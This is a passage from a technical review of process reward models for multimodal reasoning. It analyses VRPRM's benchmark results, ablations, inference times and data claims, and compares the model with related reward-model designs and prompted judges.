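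The reward was probably low because VRPRM often listed the wrong number of verdicts. The count term averaged 0.62, and it caps the reward for macro F1. In testing, the model receives one step at a time, so it can't make this mistake. The low reward therefore doesn't show that VRPRM judges badly, but much of the training signal may have been about listing the right number of verdicts, which the tests don't require. Evidence that reinforcement learning improved its judgment has to come from the benchmark.

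### Finding wrong steps

VisualProcessBench uses human step labels, so it tests whether a model trained on machine-made labels agrees with people. Chen and colleagues leave out neutral steps, as in the original test, and calculate one macro F1 score over all the remaining steps from the five problem sets.

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.18 |
| EVPV-PRM | 67.46 |
| VRPRM after supervised training | 66.77 |
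| VRPRM after reinforcement learning | 69.18 |
| The same model without its written analysis | 65.47 |
| Supervised training continued on the 40,000-example pool | 61.22 |

VRPRM leads VisualPRM by 7.0 points. It already led by 4.6 points before reinforcement learning, which added the other 2.4. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Chen and colleagues ran VisualPRM with its official code and threshold and nearly reproduced its published score.

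However, VRPRM and VisualPRM were built from different starting models, and VRPRM's was newer and already trained to reason. Kuang and colleagues measured 61.1 for a Qwen3-VL model of the same size that had not been trained as a reward model, although they counted neutral steps as correct. A model from this family may thus be about as good as VisualPRM even without reward-model training. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model, someone would have to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with VisualPRM's method and data.

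Skipping the written analysis at test time lowers VRPRM's score by 3.7 points. This drop shows how much the analysis helps a model that has learned to use it, not how well a model trained without analyses would do. The output format also changes, because without the analysis the model lists all its verdicts at once instead of answering step by step. Even so, this version beats VisualPRM by 3.3 points, so almost half of VRPRM's lead doesn't depend on writing an analysis at test time.

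The last row of the table is meant to show that the improvement comes from reinforcement learning and not just from more labels. Continuing with supervised training lowered the score by 5.6 points, which does suggest that the labels alone are not enough. But that control differs from reinforcement learning in several ways:

- It trained the model on verdicts without analyses, so the model may have lost some of its ability to reason.
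- The pool yielded only 13,501 training conversations.
- Its learning rate was 100 times as high.

The control model predicted 98.9% of the tokens correctly on held-out data but did poorly on the human labels, possibly because it learned to predict how rollouts turn out rather than to find errors. A better control would train the model on its own written analyses of the same solutions, keeping only those whose verdicts match the labels. UnifiedReward-Think gained slightly more from this kind of training than from GRPO.

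### What earlier versions add

An earlier version of the paper applied the two-stage method to three starting models. Two of them, MiMo-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, could already reason. The table gives the macro F1 on VisualProcessBench, averaged over the five sets of problems. These averages are not directly comparable with the combined scores above.

| Starting model | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Final model, no analysis |
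|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 53.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 63.4 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 61.4 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 68.6 |

Before any training, both reasoning models scored about as high as VisualPRM (61.0 on this measure). Imitating analyses by Claude 3.7 Sonnet made them slightly worse, and reinforcement learning then added 12 to 13 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added only 3.9 points.

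The value of the analysis also varied. Removing it cost 12.3 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 1.3 and 1.4 with the reasoning models. StepWiser's 7-billion-parameter judge, by comparison, gained about 12 points each from reinforcement learning and from writing an analysis. Perhaps the reasoning models learned during training to make most of their judgments without writing them out. If so, a developer could run them without analyses and lose very little. (The MiMo results need some caution, because the text of the same version gives the final model's score as 66.4, while the table of results gives 72.9.)

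The earlier version also tested how well each model located the first error. The Qwen2.5-VL version of VRPRM scored 49.7, only slightly above the 48.4 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with no further training. VisualPRM scored 25.6, probably because it tends to give low scores to harmless first steps, and one wrongly low score at the start is enough to get the location wrong.

### Time per solution

Writing an analysis makes VRPRM much slower. The earlier version reports these average times per solution on the MMMU part of the benchmark.

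| Model | Tokens written with analysis | Time with analysis | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPRM from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 340 | 16.94 s | 0.39 s |
| VRPRM from MiMo-VL-7B | 1,029 | 20.40 s | 0.40 s |
| VRPRM from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 584 | 23.06 s | 0.30 s |
| VisualPRM-8B | | | 0.07 s |

Judging eight candidates one after another, at 16.94 seconds each, would take 2 minutes and 16 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds without the analysis and less than 1 second with VisualPRM.

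The times depend heavily on the software and hardware. The MiMo version wrote three times as many tokens as the Qwen2.5-VL version in only 20% more time, and VisualPRM was about five times as fast as VRPRM run without an analysis, though both wrote ten tokens. In the October 2026 tests, the server processed many solutions at once on newer H200 GPUs, and the model could write at most 1,024 tokens of analysis. These tests measure the time for one solution on a busy server, which may be longer than on an idle one.

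The version without an analysis looks like the better choice for training a policy model, especially with a starting model that loses only about a point.

### Choosing among eight answers

When VRPRM chose among eight answers from the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 36.90% to 58.67%. This 21.8-point gain is far larger than those from similar reward models. VisualPRM raised the same model's accuracy by 8.4 points in its developers' tests, and EVPV-PRM's average result with that model was only 1.3 points above VisualPRM's. The benchmarks differ somewhat between papers, but EVPV-PRM is only 1.7 points behind VRPRM at finding wrong steps, which suggests that their gains should be much closer.

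The same mismatch is clearer after supervised training alone, when the Qwen2.5-VL version of VRPRM was about one point better than VisualPRM at finding wrong steps but 9.0 points better at choosing answers (51.0% against 42.1%).

A judge can pick a correct answer only if at least one of the eight is correct, so the share of such problems is the highest score it can reach. Chen and colleagues plot this limit as "Pass@K" above their Best-of-N curves. In the GM-PRM tests, it was between 62.5% and 65.3% for three fairly small policy models. If the limit is similar here, VRPRM picked a correct answer for 90% to 94% of the problems that had one, while a random choice would have been correct for 57% to 59% of them.

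That would be remarkable for a judge with a macro F1 of 69. The ceiling could be higher on these six benchmarks, particularly if many of their questions are multiple-choice. With four options, at least one of eight random guesses is right 90% of the time. But a lucky guess usually comes with faulty steps, so a judge that checked only the steps should often reject it.

VRPRM might be choosing well because it solves the problems itself. Its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, is newer and stronger at reasoning than the policy model it judges. If VRPRM works out the answer, it can favor whichever candidate agrees, even one with poor reasoning. This is a legitimate way to select answers, but the result should then be compared with the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking when it answers the questions directly. If that accuracy is above 58.67%, a user would do better to ask that model for the answer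 than to have VRPRM judge eight attempts by a weaker one.

### The reference answer in the prompt

The other possible explanation is that the judge had access to the answer. In both stages of training, VRPRM's prompt includes the reference answer and instructs the model to take it into account. The verifier in *Generative Verifiers* was never given one.

VRPRM is given the reference answer during training, so it can learn the easier method of comparing the solution's last line with that answer and then looking for where the solution went wrong. This method doesn't work on VisualProcessBench because the prompt doesn't include the reference answer. This mismatch probably lowers VRPRM's benchmark score, so removing the reference answer from training might improve it.

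A reference answer in the prompt would invalidate the Best-of-8 result, because the judge would only have to pick the candidate that matches it, and its accuracy would approach the maximum possible. The appendix lists the inputs at test time as the question, the complete solution and the images, and does not mention a reference answer. But it describes only one procedure and gives no separate prompt for Best-of-8.

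The most natural reading is that the judge did not see the reference answer, but the gain is so large that the exact prompt still matters. Rerunning the selection with and without the reference answer could help settle the question. If the published 58.67% matched the run without it, the result would hold.

### From 118% to 59%

The August 2025 abstract of VRPRM claims a relative improvement of up to 118% in Best-of-N, while the October 2026 version claims at most 59.0%. *PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a relative improvement of more than 100% for VRPRM, similar to the earlier figure.

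The two figures measure different things. The earlier version's 118% matches the relative gain on a single benchmark, LogicVista, where the 8-billion-parameter policy model rose from 36.38% to 79.46%. That version shows a larger relative gain on MathVision, where accuracy tripled from 17.00% to 51.44%. The newer figure is the relative gain in average accuracy, from 36.90% to 58.67%, and the table compares these averages.

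| | Earlier version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5 | 6 |
| Accuracy with one answer | 32.84% | 36.90% |
| Accuracy with VRPRM choosing among eight | 59.65% | 58.67% |
| Gain in percentage points | 26.8 | 21.8 |
| Relative gain | 82% | 59% |

Measured the same way, the relative gain fell from 82% to 59%, and accuracy after selection barely changed. Relative gains also look larger when the starting accuracy is low, so percentage points are better for comparing policy models. The "over 100%" figure applies to individual benchmarks and to an earlier model.

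The gains were also uneven in the earlier version. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter policy model's result on MathVision from 33.95% to 51.44%, but lowered its result on WeMath from 44.29% to 36.71%, which is close to its result with VisualPRM. WeMath results also fell for both larger policy models.

The claim about data efficiency has changed less. Chen and colleagues originally reported using 3,600 written analyses and 50,000 labeled solutions, compared with VisualPRM's 400,000. The newer model uses 1,378 analyses and a pool of 40,000 solutions. These numbers measure the amount of training data but not the cost of labeling it. The 40,000 solutions are the ones with clear labels from VisualPRM's much larger collection, and finding them required running rollouts on the discarded solutions too. A developer starting in a new subject would have to pay for all of those rollouts.

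Developers also need to check which VRPRM they are using. The *Qwen3 VRPRM 4B* model card on Hugging Face describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the earlier set of 3,600 analyses, so the score of 69.18 doesn't apply to it.

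## Which combinations exist, and the argument for unified designs

Four yes/no features allow 16 kinds of reward model. Chen and colleagues compare VRPRM with nine earlier models on these features. Of the ten, only VRPRM has all four.

| Reward model | Scores steps | Takes images | Reasons in writing | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | no | no | yes | yes |
| RM-R1 | no | no | yes | yes |
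| Think-RM | no | no | yes | yes |
| R1-Reward | no | yes | yes | yes |
| UnifiedReward-Think | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen-VL-PRM | yes | yes | no | no |
| GenPRM | yes | no | yes | no |
| VisualPRM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Athena-PRM | yes | yes | no | no |
| VRPRM | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The ten models cover only five of the 16 combinations. Chen and colleagues describe two lines of research that "have not intersected": one on models that reason before judging whole answers, and one on models that score steps without reasoning or reinforcement learning. By their account, GenPRM comes closest to combining the two, but it reads only text and was trained only by imitation.

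For text, the verifier in *RL Tango* (May 2025) and the StepWiser judge of Xiong and colleagues (August 2025) had already combined step scoring, written reasoning and training by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cite neither, even in the October 2026 version of their paper.

### All 16 combinations

| What it scores | Input | Written reasoning | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
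| Whole answer | Text | No | Cobbe and colleagues' verifier | None found |
| Whole answer | Text | Yes | Reasoning model in *Generative Verifiers* | RM-R1, RRM, Think-RM |
| Whole answer | Images | No | ImageReward, PickScore | Control for UnifiedReward-Think |
| Whole answer | Images | Yes | R1-Reward, imitation only | R1-Reward, UnifiedReward-Think |
| Steps | Text | No | Math-Shepherd | Control for StepWiser; Gadetsky and colleagues' model |
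| Steps | Text | Yes | ThinkPRM, GenPRM | StepWiser, RL Tango |
| Steps | Images | No | VisualPRM, Athena-PRM, Qwen-VL-PRM | None found |
| Steps | Images | Yes | GM-PRM, TIM-PRM | GUI-Critic-R1, OS-Oracle, VRPRM |

Some of these examples are controls, which developers trained only to measure what written reasoning or reinforcement learning adds. A control may appear only as one row in a results table, so "none found" doesn't mean that none exists.

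A few scalar step scorers are hard to classify. According to Liu and colleagues, VerifierQ uses offline Q-learning and TDRM uses temporal-difference learning. Both methods come from reinforcement learning, but they estimate future reward instead of rewarding the model for correct judgments. *Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model that estimates the value of an action on a screen. The model has "Q" in its name but was trained as an ordinary yes/no classifier, so it belongs in the same cell as VisualPRM.

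Both empty cells combine reinforcement learning with no written reasoning. Developers have little obvious reason to try this, because if the whole output is one verdict token and the label is known, supervised training can teach the model the right token directly, without sampling judgments.

The two methods do differ in how hard they push. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to the labeled verdict. For a large group and before any clipping, the push on the log-odds of that verdict is

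$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1 - p \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO: } \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ both equal 0.5. At $p = 0.01$, where the model gives the label a very low probability, the push from cross-entropy is 0.99 and the push from GRPO is only 0.10. GRPO's smaller push helps if such labels are often wrong, as rollout labels can be, but it also slows the correction of the model's worst mistakes. This difference may partly explain why reinforcement learning helped StepWiser's judges even without written reasoning.

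Reinforcement learning might also help a scalar step scorer that reads images. When VRPRM skips its analysis at test time, it scores 61.6 on VisualProcessBench after supervised training and 65.5 after reinforcement learning, even though it wrote analyses during the reinforcement learning stage. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to give verdicts without analysis from the start would fill the empty cell, with 65.5 as the baseline.

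### Was VRPRM the first with all four features?

In a paper first submitted on August 5, 2025, Chen and colleagues write that VRPRM is, to their knowledge, the first multimodal process reward model with written reasoning and reinforcement learning. Two months earlier, *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented GUI-Critic-R1, the screen critic with all four features.

GUI-Critic-R1 is a process reward model under the definition used here, because each phone action it judges is a step in the agent's attempt at a task. The broad claim is therefore wrong. Calling the model a "critic" doesn't change what it does. Seeing only one proposed action at a time doesn't disqualify it either, since StepWiser also judges one new chunk at a time.

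VRPRM may well be the first such model in a narrower sense, for written solutions to problems with images. GUI-Critic-R1 was trained on recorded taps and clicks, and nothing suggests it could check a geometry solution. *OS-Oracle* (2025), the other screen critic with all four features, appeared in December, after VRPRM.

### Whose steps count

Researchers also disagree about how to classify individual models. In *PaLMR* (March 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues list UnifiedReward-Think among process reward models. Chen and colleagues do not count it as one, and Liu and colleagues list it as an outcome model.

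The disagreement seems to come from the two meanings of "steps". UnifiedReward-Think reasons step by step, but it does not score the steps of the answers it compares. In its reinforcement learning stage, Wang, Li and colleagues rewarded only the format and the final verdict. Besides its analysis, the model outputs a single preference between two answers, whereas StepWiser outputs a verdict on every step. UnifiedReward-Think is therefore an outcome reward model in the sense used here.

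Li, Yan and colleagues also wrongly state that VisualPRM and VRPRM rely on human preference comparisons. Both models learned from rollout labels.

### The argument for combining everything

Chen and colleagues ask how a reward model that does not reason can reliably guide a policy model that does, and they treat the missing combination as an opening worth filling. A general argument for building the missing combinations needs four premises:

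1. Each feature helps by itself.
2. The gains survive when one model has several features.
3. One combined model is cheaper or more reliable than several specialized ones.
4. A combination is missing because nobody has tried it.

Each feature helps only with some tasks. Step scores help locate errors, but Lee and colleagues found no advantage over whole-answer scores when a scalar model chose answers in 14 subjects. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a vision-language model to score steps raised macro F1 on VisualProcessBench by 16% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Written reasoning made RRM much better at judging reasoning tasks but slightly worse at judging chat. A developer who needs to rank chat replies would gain little from a model with all four features.

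### Do the gains add up?

Three experiments varied two features separately. The interaction in the table is the gain from both features together minus the sum of their separate gains. A positive interaction means the features reinforce each other.

| Experiment | Features added | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser, 1.5B | reasoning, RL | −1.0 | +10.2 | +12.1 | +2.9 |
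| VRPRM, 8B | reasoning, RL | +5.1 | +3.8 | +7.6 | −1.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, 14 subjects | reasoning, step scores | +3.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |

In the small StepWiser judge, reasoning helped only after reinforcement learning. In VRPRM, it helped both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning overlapped, perhaps because the starting model could already reason. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, scoring individual steps eliminated the entire benefit of reasoning.

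The experiments use different measures, so we can't compare the sizes of their interactions, and a difference of one to three points could be chance. VRPRM's figures also come from switching reasoning off at test time, whereas Xiong and colleagues trained a separate judge without it. Still, adding up gains from separate studies is not a safe way to predict the quality of a combined model. Model size also matters, since reasoning helped StepWiser's larger judge much more than its smaller one.

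Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect step scores and reinforcement learning to work well together. Random guesses rarely match every step label, and a partly right judgment can earn a partial reward, so lucky guesses add less noise to training.

This argument is sound, but step labels may not be necessary. Fan and colleagues' model became much better at finding errors even though its reward depended only on its verdicts on whole answers.

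A proper test of the second premise would train every combination from the same starting model on the same problems and repeat each training run. None of these experiments varied more than two features.

### One model or several

A combined model saves memory and maintenance, but it can be slow. In the October 2026 tests, VRPRM took 2.1 seconds per solution with its analysis and 0.55 seconds without, while VisualPRM took 0.41 seconds. Because VRPRM has both modes, a developer could use it alone as a cascade, scoring every solution quickly and writing an analysis only for the doubtful ones. If 20% were doubtful, the average time would be 0.55 + 0.2 × 2.1 ≈ 0.97 seconds per solution.

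Reliability is a better argument for separate models. Suppose two scorers make independent errors, each missing 20% of wrong steps and rejecting 10% of correct ones. If a step has to pass both, only 4% of wrong steps get through, but the pair also rejects 19% of correct ones. VRPRM's separate step verdicts don't provide this protection because they are based on the same analysis.

Separate scorers can also use different evidence. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes two critics for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The progress critic receives the current screen, the task and the history, and reasons about whether a proposed action will help. The action critic compares screenshots from before and after the action to check whether the action had the expected effect. Each critic agreed with human experts on about 90% of 200 sampled steps.

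This division isn't always necessary. *VisCritic* (2026) uses one scalar model that compares the two screenshots and predicts whether the action succeeded, how far the task has progressed and what kind of error occurred. The two projects use different models and data, so we can't tell from them whether one critic or two would be better.

A separate component can also improve several judges, as the fact extractor from Wang, Guan and colleagues did. A developer can replace that extractor without retraining the judge, which is impossible when one network both extracts the facts and judges the answer.

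### Why a combination may be missing

GUI-Critic-R1 had already combined all four features. A combination can also be missing because it failed and nobody published the result, because it requires too many resources, or because developers can manage without it. Wang, Fu and colleagues, for example, chose a one-token critic for phone agents because they considered written reasoning too slow.

When training a policy model, a checker or extra rollouts may replace a process reward model, as in two methods that train no separate scorer. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares each step of an answer with labeled reference steps, using simple rules that match numbers, symbols and words. *ProcessThinker* (2026) gets its step rewards from rollouts and reports better results than its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on four video benchmarks.

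These methods need references, which are often available for training problems but usually not for new ones, so they cannot replace a reward model for choosing among answers to new questions.

The most useful missing design may also lie outside the grid. Some policy models now edit or mark up images as they reason, for instance by cropping a region or drawing a line. *Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images* points out that earlier process reward models score only the written steps. It introduces DiscPRM, a scalar model that also judges these image operations and whether the text agrees with them. The paper reports gains of more than 5% from using it to choose among answers. The four choices don't distinguish DiscPRM from VisualPRM, because both score steps and take images.

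### Other meanings of "unified"

Researchers also call reward models "unified" for reasons that have little to do with the four choices. UnifiedReward and Omni-Reward, for example, each cover many tasks and kinds of media. Other designs combine step and outcome scores. DuaShepherd (Liu and colleagues) and BiRM both do this with two output layers. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) uses separate critics for single actions and for the whole attempt, and a consensus rule decides whether the attempt was correct.

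In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (January 2026), "unified" means that an agent learns from both scores and written critiques. The reward model, Agent-RRM, reads the full record of an agent's attempt, reasons about it, writes a short critique and gives the whole attempt one score from 0 to 1. This makes it an outcome reward model, although its developers say the score evaluates "process performance". They avoided step scores because of the labeling cost and the risk of reward hacking.

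Agent-RRM and the agent, Reagent, both started from Qwen3-8B. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the example judgments used to train Agent-RRM, so Agent-RRM may have learned that model's mistakes. Agent-RRM does not need a reference answer when it judges.

The developers tested three ways of using its output. In Reagent-C, an untrained agent reads the critique of its first attempt and tries again. In Reagent-R, the score is part of the training reward:

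$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\, R_{\text{model}}.$$

If the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and a right one at least 1. The score can therefore rank wrong answers among themselves but never rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Reagent-U combines the score and the critique. The agent makes several first attempts at a question and revises each one after reading its critique. A GRPO update then compares all the first and revised attempts as one group, so a revision that succeeds can be compared with first attempts that failed.

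| Attempt | Checker | Agent-RRM score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.56 |
| B, first | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.68 |
| A, revised | 1 | 0.9 | 1.27 | +1.73 |
| B, revised | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.50 |

With the checker alone and no revisions, this group would provide no training signal. The critique helped the agent find a correct answer, which training can reinforce. At test time, the agent works without critiques.

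The table shows accuracy on five of the 12 benchmarks. (GAIA here is a set of questions for general assistants, unrelated to the phone critic of the same name.)

| Version | GAIA, text only | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 53.6 | 46.7 |
| Reagent-C: critiques, no training | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 61.6 | 56.7 |
| Trained with the checker only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
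| Reagent-R: checker and scores | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 | 53.3 |
| Reagent-U: checker, scores and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 | 60.0 |

Adding the scores improved results on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, all except GSM8K. Adding the critiques improved ten of them further. Some of these differences are small. On the text part of GAIA, for example, Reagent-U answered seven more of the 103 questions correctly than Reagent-R. But the gains are consistent enough to suggest a real benefit.

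Reagent-U also trains on twice as many attempts per question as Reagent-R if both start with the same number of first attempts. The developers could find out how much the critiques contribute by giving Reagent-R the same total number of attempts. They also did not compare critiques with step scores from a similar reward model, so their results do not show which kind of detailed feedback is better.

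The results support using scores and critiques together more than they support having all four features. Agent-RRM does not score steps, and the agent handles images through a tool that describes them in text.

### Prompting a general model instead

A developer may not need to train a reward model at all. With a suitable prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only two points below VRPRM on VisualProcessBench. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VRPRM's starting model, scored 42.5, worse than random guessing, when it had to give one-token verdicts in VRPRM's format. Part of VRPRM's training may have only taught it to use that format.

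*Genesis* (2026), from October, uses a prompted language model with a rubric to train vision-language models. The developers created training problems by editing photographs so that the correct answer changed. For a counting question, an edit might add an object to the scene. Each problem comes with a reference chain of reasoning in four steps: observe the image, identify the key elements, do the task and give the answer.

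During training, the judge rates the policy model's reasoning from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- Logical validity: each step follows from earlier steps and the visual evidence.
- Completeness: the steps match those in the reference chain.
- Process consistency: the steps form a coherent chain without contradictions.

The total reward is a weighted sum of the rubric score, a format reward and a final-answer reward, which has the largest weight. Although the criteria refer to steps, the policy model receives one combined reward for the whole response.

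The developers compared this reward with one for the final answer alone on a 32-billion-parameter model, keeping the data, optimizer and amount of computation the same.

| Benchmark | Answer reward only | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroBench subquestions | 28.44 | 29.94 |
| MathVista | 82.20 | 82.40 |
| MMMU | 75.22 | 75.44 |
| MMMU-Pro | 66.42 | 66.47 |
| EMMA | 45.23 | 46.48 |
| LogicVista | 66.22 | 68.46 |
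| Average | 60.6 | 61.5 |

Training raised the model's average by about seven points from 54.6. The rubric accounts for 0.9 of those points, and the new data and the answer reward account for about six. On the main ZeroBench questions, the model scored 3 with or without the rubric. The rubric is a modest improvement at best, and its judge needs a reference chain for every problem.

*PaLMR* uses a prompted judge more strictly. Gemini first lists the objects and relations in each training image. A language model then uses that list to judge whether the policy model's reasoning is more faithful to the image than a reference response. If it is not, the policy model gets no reward, even for a correct answer. Compared with plain GRPO on the same 4,700 problems, *PaLMR* raised accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucinations, from 66.7% to 70.9%. The average gain over five benchmarks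 was 1.6 points, but accuracy on MathVista fell slightly, from 74.1% to 73.8%.

Neither project tested its prompted judge against a trained process reward model such as VRPRM. A fair comparison would train the same policy model with each and count the compute used by every call to the judge. A prompted model with 30 billion parameters can easily take more compute to run than a trained one with 8 billion.
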